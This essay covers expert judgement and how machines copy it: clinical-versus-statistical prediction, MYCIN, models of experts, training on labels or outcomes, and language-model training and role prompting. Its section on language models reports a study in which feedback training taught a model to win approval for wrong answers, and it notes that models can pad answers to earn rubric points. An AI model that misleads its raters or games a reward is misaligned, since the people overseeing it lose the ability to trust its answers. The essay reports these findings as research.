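# Can machines simulate expert judgement, and what does that mean for human oversight?

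## What expert judgement is and what counts as synthetic expertise

Expert judgement is a trained person's assessment of a case where no rule fully settles the answer. For example, a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, might see a small pale spot in one lung on a CT scan of a smoker's chest. The spot may be an early cancer, a scar from an old infection or a blood vessel seen end-on. Guidelines give thresholds for size and growth that settle the easy cases. For the rest, the radiologist has to consider the edge of the spot, the tissue around it and the patient's history, and then recommend a biopsy, a repeat scan or no further action.

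A biopsy can later show whether a radiologist was right about a spot on a scan. The answer used to mark a judgement right or wrong is called its reference standard. Many spots are never biopsied, so the standard has to be something weaker, such as several years without growth or the verdict of a panel of other radiologists.

Many radiologists now work with a decision support system, which is software that gives a person information, a recommendation or a draft decision on a case. On this scan it might circle the spot, estimate the probability of cancer or draft the report. Some of these systems do parts of the job as well as the doctor does, and people have begun to use the term "synthetic expertise", though they mean quite different things by it. Understanding what the doctor is doing, and when the doctor's judgement deserves trust, helps to sort those meanings out.

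### How experts reach a judgement

*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), a paper on getting language models to make specialist assessments, describes expert judgement in deliberately simple terms. The expert organises the cues in a case, assesses them, and weighs them by how much they matter to the question. For the lung spot, the cues would include its edge, its density and the patient's age. Experts rarely experience judgement this way, because they have absorbed their knowledge so thoroughly that it often seems automatic, even instantaneous.

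The psychologist Herbert Simon explained this speed by saying that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts this definition. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuitive judgement and Gary Klein its successes, and they wrote the article to find out where they disagreed. They cite an estimate that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight and that a strong player needs about a decade to learn them. In early work on fire crews, Klein and colleagues found that commanders usually thought of one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if they foresaw it failing. The researchers had expected the commanders to compare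 two options before acting.

Much of what experts recognise is tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study of nurses in intensive care for newborns who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers drew out a list of cues by taking them through particular incidents one at a time. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and turned them into a training programme. At least some tacit knowledge can therefore be put into words, but a textbook written before the study would not have contained the unpublished cues, and neither would a computer program based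 on it.

### When an expert deserves trust

If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognise, and the expert must have had a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein therefore set two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, with stable links between cues that can in principle be identified and what happens next, which they call the validity of the environment. Second, the expert needs long practice in that environment, with quick, unequivocal feedback.

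A burning building very probably shows signs before it collapses, so a commander can learn to recognise them. There are probably no public signs of a share's future price, because the current price would already reflect them. Long-range political forecasting also lacks reliable signs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task. An environment can involve luck and still be valid. Poker counts as highly valid because good bets reliably improve a player's chances, even though any one of them can lose.

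Feedback can mislead even where the environment is regular. For example, an early twentieth-century physician seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and made the predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein class medicine as a field of fairly high validity, but a radiologist reading lung scans gets uneven feedback. A biopsy soon shows whether a suspicious spot was cancer. If the radiologist dismisses the spot instead, there is no feedback unless the patient returns years later with cancer, possibly to a different hospital. A radiologist can therefore learn a good deal about false alarms but rather little about misses.

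This kind of unevenness seems to be normal. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether experienced people in them showed real skill. He found it in livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, but not in stockbrokers, court judges or intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors belonged to both groups because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. An auditor, for example, may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less so on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. "Is this person an expert?" is therefore usually too broad a question, and the same will be true for machines.

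An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their expertise, because it tends to follow how coherent the information is, even when the information is weak. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, instead look for performance that is both superior and reproducible. Many experts fall short on reproducibility, since people often reach different conclusions when shown the same case twice. This inconsistency is large enough that a statistical model built from an expert's own past judgements usually outperforms that expert on new cases.

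Experts can disagree about the facts or about what to do given the facts. Suppose one radiologist wants a biopsy of a spot on a lung scan and another does not. They may see different things in the image, in which case a biopsy will show that at least one of them is mistaken. Or they may agree that the chance of cancer is about one in ten but disagree about whether that justifies a biopsy, which no biopsy result can settle. *What is an expert?*, a philosophical paper, holds that experts may legitimately disagree. Using a panel as the reference standard hides such disagreement, because a dissenter is counted as wrong whatever is in the lung.

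### The expert against the formula

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men who came up for parole in Illinois, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) compares the results with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists.

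| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| The other psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |

The tally also covered every man, while the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give a somewhat different account, in which three psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success but far worse at predicting failure. On either account, a sum that any clerk could do was competitive with professional judgement. The psychiatrists also differed greatly in how often their warnings came true.

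The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* collected about 20 studies comparing the two methods. In clinical prediction, a person combines the facts informally in their head. In statistical or mechanical prediction, an equation, table or program combines them and always gives the same answer for the same facts. According to a later count by Grove and Meehl, the statistical method did as well or better in every study. In one, counsellors predicted new college students' grades using interviews, personality tests and an eight-page form, while an equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The equation did about as well as the counsellors for women and clearly better for men.

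Grove and Meehl also reported a meta-analysis of 136 studies. They treated a difference in accuracy as meaningful only if it was at least about as large as the difference between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. In most of the studies the clinician had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the clinician. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full report of the same analysis, adds that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, even though one would expect people to be good at using that kind of evidence.

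Kahneman and Klein think people do worse than formulas because most of these tasks have low validity. People usually find strong cues by themselves, but they are bad at finding weak ones and applying them consistently, while a formula does both.

Recht has a different explanation, which is that the scoring nearly guarantees the result. Suppose a judge gives each patient a probability $p$ that the spot is cancer, and let $y$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. A common penalty is the squared error $(p-y)^2$, known as the Brier score, averaged over all patients. Under Meehl's rules patients with the same recorded data $x$ must get the same $p$. Let $q_x$ be the share of those patients who turn out to have cancer. The average penalty for the group is

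$$q_x(1-p)^2 + (1-q_x)\,p^2,$$

which is smallest when $p = q_x$. The best possible answer is the group's own rate, and a formula fitted to enough past patients will come close to it, provided that future patients resemble past ones. Once everyone agrees to score by averages over recorded data, there is not much left for intuition to do.

One objection is that the expert may notice something outside the recorded data. Meehl's example is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but this Friday has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot such exceptions. His remedy was to record each time they say "this one is different" and count how often they are right.

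Later readers tend to forget that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers and data that a machine can read. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht adds that formulas become less accurate as the population changes, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they stop working well. In 1954 a lung scan fell outside Meehl's limits because a person had to look at the image and record what it showed. Software now reads the image directly, so Meehl's question applies to the radiologist's central task.

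In more recent medical studies, clinicians have distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients about as well as models have. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) is a systematic review of 41 studies comparing clinicians with models at predicting patient outcomes. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk estimate than one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.73 for models and 0.71 for clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the model and 35 favoured the clinician. Models were better calibrated, meaning that the risks they predicted were closer to how often the outcomes occurred, but only four studies compared calibration. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so the review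 does not overturn Meehl's findings. It is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's account, in which people in a fairly regular field should find the main cues and fall short mostly on consistency.

### Three meanings of synthetic expertise

The fullest definition comes from Fulbright and Walters (2022), in *Synthetic Expertise*. They mean a human and one or more machines working as an ensemble. A machine partner, which they call a "cog", is any agent, device or algorithm that performs, mimics or replaces at least one cognitive process. They write $W$ for an amount of cognitive processing and add up the contributions:

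$$W^* = W_{hum} + \sum_i W_{cog}^{\,i}$$

The ensemble has synthetic expertise when its total reaches that of an expert in the field:

$$W^* \geq W_{expert}$$

A further ratio, the augmentation factor $A^+ = W_{cog}/W_{hum}$, compares the amount of thinking done by the machine with the amount done by the human. Someone who asks a phone for the time in the middle of a task has an $A^+$ far below 1. As the machine takes over more of the work, $A^+$ rises and the ensemble moves up a scale of six levels.

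| Level | Name | Division of the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No augmentation | The human does all of it |
| 1 | Assistive tools | The human thinks, with help from an abacus, a calculator or ordinary software |
| 2 | Low-level cognition | The machine recognises patterns, classifies and handles speech; the human makes every high-level decision |
| 3 | High-level cognition | The machine understands concepts, criticises and converses |
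| 4 | Creative autonomy | The machine produces new work unsupervised, from human inspiration |
| 5 | Artificial intelligence | The machine does all of it |

Software that circles a spot on a lung scan belongs at level 2. Fulbright and Walters placed the deep learning of their day at that level and expected level 3 to come later. A current language model that discusses possible diagnoses with the radiologist and criticises the draft report fits their description of level 3.

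They contrast this with an "artificial expert", a non-biological system that has every skill and kind of knowledge an expert needs. With an artificial expert, $W_{hum}$ falls to zero and $A^+$ becomes meaningless. They prefer "synthetic" for the ensemble because "artificial" suggests something unreal, and they regard the ensemble's thinking as real.

Other researchers use "synthetic expert" for almost exactly what Fulbright and Walters would call artificial, a system that replaces the expert, though usually on one narrow task. Schächter, Pechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling*, needed judgements about children with spinal muscular atrophy, a rare muscle-wasting disease, from doctors who had little time to give them. They instead described each child's motor abilities to a language model in words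 and had it choose between every pair of candidate disease types, in both orders to catch inconsistent answers. They then used the judgements to train a statistical model that compresses each child's record and reconstructs it. The share of reconstructions that changed the child's disease type fell from about 11 to 7 percent. That figure measures how stable the labels are, not whether a doctor would agree with them, but the statistical model also got better at predicting which motor milestones the children reached.

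*Scalable Delphi* (2026) does something similar with risk estimates. It gives a language model five expert personas, has them estimate in two rounds, and compares the results with those of human panels, including one of 22 ice-sheet specialists who had forecast sea-level rise. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that such simulated experts had not been empirically validated, but there was strong interest in testing them because human experts are scarce and expensive. In marketing research, Daniel Ringel built a "synthetic expert" that, according to AI at Wharton's *AI and Innovation*, outperformed crowdsourced amateurs, academic experts and ChatGPT-4. A system can also fit the description without being called a synthetic expert. In a 2026 study in *Science*, reported by epocrates, blinded physicians rated a model's diagnoses in 76 emergency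 cases as equal to or better than those of attending physicians.

Business writers use the phrase "synthetic expertise" as a warning. Britenet's company blog post *AI risks in business* uses it for professional-looking output, such as a contract clause or an interpretation of a regulation, that someone has produced with AI and nobody qualified has checked. The output may be correct, but nobody in the organisation could tell whether it is.

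The research uses of "synthetic expertise" all involve expert-level judgement produced by a machine, or by a person and a machine together. The business use doesn't require the judgement to be good, so the term can describe either an achievement or a hazard.

### Problems with adding up the work

Fulbright and Walters's formula adds human and machine work with no negative terms, so it cannot account for a partner who makes the result worse. This can happen with the lung scan, where a radiologist who would have been right alone may defer to a confident false alarm from the machine.

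A radiologist might classify 80 of 100 scans correctly and a system 90. Suppose both are right on 75 scans, only the radiologist on 5, only the system on 15, and neither on the last 5. If their joint answer is always one of the two individual answers, the pair can classify between 75 and 95 scans correctly. Their joint score depends on whose answer they use for each of the 20 scans that only one of them classified correctly, but the sum $W^*$ is the same in every case.

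The formula also lacks a unit. Fulbright and Walters describe $W$ only as "a measure of cognitive processing" and give no procedure for measuring it in a person or for putting a person and a neural network on one scale. For evidence, they use performance instead, which they say may mean time, cost, quality, revenue or the number of customers served, depending on the field. The amount of processing is also a poor proxy for expertise. Klein's fire commanders did well while considering a single option. A trainee who works through six options processes more, and so could rank above a commander by $W$ even after choosing badly.

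Their medical examples do not fill the gap. They cite an algorithm that read CT scans for lung cancer with 11 percent fewer false positives and 5 percent fewer false negatives than human readers, and conclude that a doctor working with it performs better. But those figures come from comparing the algorithm alone with doctors alone. They draw a similar but more cautious conclusion about skin lesions, where a network caught 95.0 percent of melanomas and a group of 58 dermatologists caught 86.6 percent. Their only result for a person with help, a 74 percent gain in "cognitive accuracy", comes from a case study in which experts' suggestions stood in for the machine's.

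We can save the underlying idea by dropping $W$. Experts working alone could read a set of scans with known biopsy results, and a non-expert and a system could read the same scans together. If the pair's error rate is no higher than the experts', the pair has synthetic expertise on scans of that kind. This version has a unit, the error rate, and it can show when a bad partner makes the results worse.

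### What it takes to be an expert

Error rates settle the matter only if expertise consists in results, as the psychologist Fernand Gobet thinks. *The Expertise Level* (Fulbright, 2022) quotes his definition of an expert as someone who gets far better results than most people. By this definition, a good scan-reading system is already an expert, regardless of how it works. Fulbright notes that the definition raises an old dispute over John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person produces fluent Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word.

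*Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* (Quast 2018) describes Kobe, who delivers brilliant translations from Swahili and has a spotless record, but secretly gives the work to freelancers. Quast, a philosopher, uses the case against the view that a social role is enough to make someone an expert. It is an equally good objection to Gobet's view that results are enough, because Kobe's results are superb and hardly anyone would call Kobe an expert translator. This objection does not depend on any theory of machine minds. A defender of Gobet can answer that the customer gets a good translation either way, but that is true only until the freelancers leave. Similarly, a machine's results settle whether to use it on cases like the ones in the test, but not whether it will work with a new scanner or a different population, since that depends on what has been producing the results.

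Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued, in Fulbright's summary, that intuition is a holistic human property that no computer program can capture. *Expertise and Society* adds that they located tacit knowledge in the expert's body. If they were right, a scan-reading system might imitate a radiologist but would never have a radiologist's intuition. The best reply is Simon's view that intuition is very fast retrieval of stored patterns, and later evidence has favoured it. AlphaZero, a program without a body, reached expert level at chess, Go and shogi after a few hours of playing against itself. The nurses who felt that a baby was ill also turned out to be using cues that others could learn from a course. The Dreyfus view may still hold for skills whose cues come through touch and movement, such as feeling an abdomen. It had more force against programs made of hand-written rules than it has against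 systems that learn from examples.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans also see expertise as largely tacit, but they think people acquire it by immersion in the language of those who work in a field. *Expertise and Society* reports that, on their view, it shows in how people talk and think. They separate contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it fluently with those who do. This distinction is useful for thinking about language models, which learn mainly from text. A model might discuss lung nodules as well as any radiologist and still read scans badly, and a test of written questions would not reveal that weakness. The distinction also clarifies the business writers' worry about output that merely sounds expert.

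The nurses are a problem for this view too. Their cues were missing from the literature, and they could not at first put them into words, so it is hard to see how anyone could have learned them from conversation. Quast objects to the "ubiquitous expertise" that Collins and Evans ascribe to nearly everyone, for instance in speaking a native language. For Quast, someone is an expert only in contrast to some group of laypeople, so a fluent German speaker is an expert in German on holiday in France but not at home.

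In Quast's own account, an expert must have the competence, show it in performance, and hold a role of service to people who lack it. A wine lover who identifies vintages blind but cannot say how is still competent. But the role brings obligations, so a wine expert hired to value a cellar can lose the standing of an expert by refusing to explain the price, even if it is right. In court, people can hold the role without evidence of performance. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined an Australian case with 11 expert witnesses and found information about only three witnesses' ability to apply their methods. One of the three, a bloodstain analyst, conceded on the stand that some earlier classifications had been wrong.

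The requirement to explain may be too strict, since it would have put the nurses' standing in doubt while they were outperforming the blood test. The requirement to serve is also questionable. *Pseudoexpertise* describes a hypothetical reclusive scientist who advances a field but never speaks to laypeople, and it seems odd to deny that such a person is an expert. Quast can partly answer the first objection, because a single failure to explain rarely makes anyone lose their standing. The second is harder to answer, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman's earlier definition, which *The Role of Experts in the Covid-19 Pandemic* quotes, avoids it by requiring only a large store of true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions.

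Neither Goldman's definition nor Gobet's covers who is accountable when a machine serves people as an expert. Even if a scan-reading system is more accurate than every radiologist in the hospital, a patient whose cancer it missed will still want to know why nobody ordered a biopsy and who should have to explain it.

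## How systems are made to copy expert judgement

How the system acquired its judgement partly determines what anyone could tell that patient. Engineers have four main ways of giving a machine an expert's judgement: writing down the expert's rules, fitting an equation to the expert's past decisions, training a neural network on cases with answers, or training a language model on what experts have written. All four are still in use, and they fail in different ways.

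### Rules that experts put into words

In the 1970s, a team at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, which the team worked out with infectious disease specialists. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives a plain English version of one rule, which applies to an organism that the laboratory has not yet identified. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), is shaped like a rod and grows in air, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria.

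The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and +1 (certainly true). To get the strength of a conclusion, the program takes the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, as the University of Texas' *Rule Certainty Factors* explains. Suppose the laboratory is sure about the dye test and the shape but only 0.7 certain about growth in air. The rule then supports its conclusion with a strength of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, the program combines the two strengths $X$ and $Y$ as

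$$X + Y(1 - X) = 0.56 + 0.5 \times 0.44 = 0.78.$$

The second rule halves the remaining uncertainty. MYCIN worked backwards from the question of which organisms to treat, prompting the doctor for the facts the relevant rules needed. It then listed the likely organisms and recommended a treatment.

This arithmetic counts every rule as separate evidence. Ten rules with a strength of 0.2 each add up to 0.89, even if all ten restate the same clue. The developers also acknowledged in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that a rule's strength could reflect how probable the conclusion was, how dangerous it would be to miss, or how unsure the rule's author felt. For burn patients, for example, the rules gave extra weight to one bacterium because it often kills and resists common drugs.

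The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered less than one might expect. Two members of the team reran ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1. The list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three, mainly because one antibiotic covers many organisms. Most of MYCIN's skill therefore seems to have come from the choice of rules.

Those ten cases came from the program's best-known test. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

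| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
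| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to conclude that the program matched the specialists than that it beat them. The percentages also measure the evaluators' approval, not accuracy. In one case MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four evaluators marked that treatment unacceptable because they wanted a second drug. The blinding was important because Yu had also written the meningitis rules. Even with blinding, a person had still examined each patient and decided what to put in the summary, so MYCIN copied the specialist's reasoning from findings to treatment but not the skill of getting the findings.

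Adding more knowledge to MYCIN was difficult. The system started with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, another account from the project, each addition went through a slow loop. The expert proposed a rule, a programmer entered it and reran old cases, the two discussed anything that had gone wrong, and the expert tried new cases until one failed. The programmer had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions, and the words experts used with novices were often too crude for the task. The team had also hoped that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts could only decide how strong a rule should be by comparing it with similar ones.

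The team's emails from 1976 show how hard this was. Yu was giving some rules strengths as low as 0.05 so that many small clues would add up. Bill Clancey, a student on the project, objected that a clue so weak meant nothing by itself, so the rules were no longer separate pieces of knowledge. Jan Aikins, another member, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging the system. Aikins also passed on a Stanford professor's warning that specialists elsewhere would probably disagree with the numbers.

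*Knowledge Acquisition*, an account of one researcher's work on the problem, gives this bottleneck as the main reason expert systems did not become ubiquitous. For medicine, *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003) puts more weight on the programs' poor fit with clinical work. The programs that lasted avoided both problems by doing a narrow job in the laboratory. PUFF, which interprets breathing tests, went into service in 1977 and sold to hundreds of sites. PEIRS drafted 80 to 100 laboratory reports a day with about 95 percent accuracy, and a pathologist checked them. Cabrera, Cruz and colleagues (2024) note in *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* that even a successful system of this kind is of little help with a case its rules do not cover.

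### An equation fitted to past decisions

A second method avoids the bottleneck of having experts explain their reasoning. The expert judges many cases, each described by the same few numerical measures, and a standard regression finds the weights on those measures that best reproduce the expert's judgements. The result is a model of the expert, built without using the correct answers.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, built models to copy the judgement of 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients from "least psychotic" to "most psychotic" using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted 11 weights, one for each score, to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the model's predictions with the patients' diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and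 the typical model's predictions had 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologists they copied.

It may seem odd that a copy can beat the original. The lens model equation, named after a framework by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows how it happens. It compares two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the expert's verdicts and the other predicting the truth:

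$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | The expert's accuracy: the correlation between the verdicts and the truth | to be found |
| $G$ | How well the expert's weights match the right ones: the correlation between the two regressions' predictions | 0.95 |
| $R_e$ | How predictable the truth is from a weighted sum of the cues | 0.70 |
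| $R_s$ | How predictable the expert's verdicts are from a weighted sum of the cues, usually read as consistency | 0.75 |
| $C$ | The correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained: how far the expert is right in ways a weighted sum misses | 0.10 |

With the example values, the first part of the equation is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.50. The second part is 0.10 × 0.71 × 0.66, or about 0.05. The expert's accuracy is therefore about 0.55.

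The model of the expert applies the same weights every time, so its $R_s$ is 1 and the second part disappears. Its accuracy is $G R_e$ = 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. If we switch to the model, we lose the 0.05 that came from the expert's subtler insights but gain about 0.17 by removing the inconsistency. With these values, the expert would be more accurate than the model only if $C$ were above 0.35, and for Goldberg's typical psychologist it was 0.08.

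*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. People's accuracy averaged 0.55 and that of their models 0.64. The second figure is somewhat too high because it comes from multiplying $G$ by $R_e$, not from testing the models on new cases. When Goldberg did test models on new cases, those built on a tenth of the patients still beat 72 percent of the psychologists on the rest.

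The model removes an expert's random errors but keeps the systematic ones. If every psychologist puts too much weight on the same misleading score, so will every model. The model also loses any part of the expert's judgement that a weighted sum cannot express. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the model's advantage shrank when the judges were more experienced, and when they had to work out the cues for themselves. In one of Goldberg's seven groups of patients, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical model 0.13.

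Another, simpler way to get rid of inconsistency is to average the judgements of many people. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical model, and a model fitted to that average scored slightly lower (0.33). The drawback is that 29 people have to judge every case.

It is also unclear how much of the expert's skill is in the weights. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that a model can beat clinical intuition without optimal weights, using either weights taken from a judge's own predictions or equal weights for every cue. If equal weights work, the expert's main contribution is knowing which cues matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Someone still has to supply that knowledge before the model can be used.

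### Learning from experts or from outcomes

The MYCIN team expected that learning from examples could automate much of their work if hospital records already described cases in useful terms. Early systems that learned this way produced readable rules, such as KARDIO's rules for interpreting heart tracings. Modern systems mostly use neural networks, which contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train a network, developers give it a case, compare its output with the right answer, called a label, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. The input can be an image rather than a description of one, so nobody has to decide in advance which cues to record.

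Someone has to decide what counts as the right answer in the training data. For a lung scan, the label could be a radiologist's opinion that a spot looks cancerous, or it could be the result of a later biopsy. Suppose that for a certain kind of spot, one radiologist in ten suspects cancer, but three in ten of these spots turn out to be cancer. With enough data, a network trained on radiologists' opinions will learn to answer 10 percent, and a network trained on biopsy results will learn to answer 30 percent. Both match their labels, but the first underestimates how often these patients have cancer.

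Expert labels have the advantage of being available for every case. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that detects eye damage from diabetes. To train it, 54 eye doctors graded about 128,000 photographs, with at least three grades for each. A network trained this way can become more reliable than any one of the experts who graded its photographs, for the same reason that Goldberg's average beat the typical psychologist. But it cannot learn to recognise signs that all of those experts overlook.

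Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade from radiologists. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a network to predict patients' own pain reports from the X-rays. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent. The X-rays contained relevant information that the standard grading scale left out, and a network trained on the grades would have left it out too.

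Outcomes also have problems as training data. One is that they are missing for many cases, and not at random. Biopsy results exist mainly for spots that already worried a radiologist, so a network trained only on them learns as little about missed cancers as the radiologist does.

Outcomes also reflect what doctors did. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on pneumonia patients that rated those with asthma as less likely to die. In the data they did die less often, because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Sometimes the recorded outcome is only a stand-in for the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a system that measured illness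 by the cost of a patient's care. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the system gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients.

Expert judgement includes deciding what to do about a prediction as well as making one. A network can learn from outcomes how likely a spot is to be cancer, but it can learn when to recommend a biopsy only from people's decisions or an explicit instruction. It would therefore be sensible to train the network to estimate the probability from outcomes, where the outcome data are good enough, and have people set the threshold for a biopsy openly.

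### How language models come to answer like experts

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, including textbooks, case reports, court judgments and clinical guidelines. Predicting the end of a case report well requires something like the knowledge of the doctor who wrote it, so the model learns a great deal of medicine without anyone asking a doctor a question. It also learns what non-experts have written about the same diseases. It can't learn from pretraining anything that nobody wrote down, such as the cues the neonatal nurses were using before researchers interviewed them.

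A pretrained model continues documents, which is not the same as giving good advice, so developers train it further on answers that people have written. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, adapted a model to medical questions using only a few dozen examples from clinicians. A panel of clinicians judged 61.9 percent of the model's long answers to be in line with scientific consensus before the adaptation and 92.6 percent afterwards, compared with 92.9 percent of answers written by clinicians. A few dozen examples cannot contain much medicine, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. The examples taught it what a good clinician's answer looks like.

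Systems also learn from ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on that prediction. Raters reward whatever convinces them, even if it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to check answers to difficult questions. After training on this kind of feedback, the model was correct no more often than before, but people approved more of its wrong answers. Expert raters should be harder to fool in their own field, but training still rewards the model for convincing them of anything they do not have time to check.

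More recently, developers have asked experts to write rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should or should not contain. For *HealthBench* (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations from the AI company OpenAI, 262 physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. An answer might gain points for telling someone to get emergency help and lose points for giving a wrong dose. A separate model checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used scores of this kind as the reward in training and got better results than by having a model give each answer a single overall mark.

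As with MYCIN, an expert puts knowledge into words, one condition at a time, and attaches a number to each. But a rubric is only used to recognise a good answer, while MYCIN's rules had to produce one, so a rubric can be incomplete and still be useful. The bottleneck remains, because a model gets no credit for mentioning something that the physician did not think to list, and it can gain points by padding its answer with items that are likely to be on the list. For mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid these problems by rewarding answers that pass a mechanical check, but no such check exists for most medical or legal advice.

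### Telling a model to be an expert

Many users try to get expert judgement simply by starting a request with a phrase such as "you are an experienced cardiologist". This seems to do little for factual questions. In *Playing Pretend*, a Prompting Science report from the Wharton School, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law. Giving a model the role of an expert in the relevant field made no significant difference to accuracy, except in one model. The role of an expert in the wrong field sometimes reduced accuracy, and roles such as a layperson or a young child often did.

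An earlier, broader experiment had a similar result. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no overall improvement over giving no role. Some roles helped on some questions, but they found no reliable way to pick the right one in advance. By contrast, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, found that models answered better when given the role of an expert in the relevant field than when given the role of an expert in a different one. The Wharton results suggest that the wrong role does harm and the right one adds little, which could explain both findings.

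This is roughly what we should expect, because a role adds no knowledge to the model. It can only change which knowledge the model draws on, and a current model already tries to give its best answer to a hard question. These experiments measured whether answers were correct, so a role might still be useful for setting the tone or level of detail.

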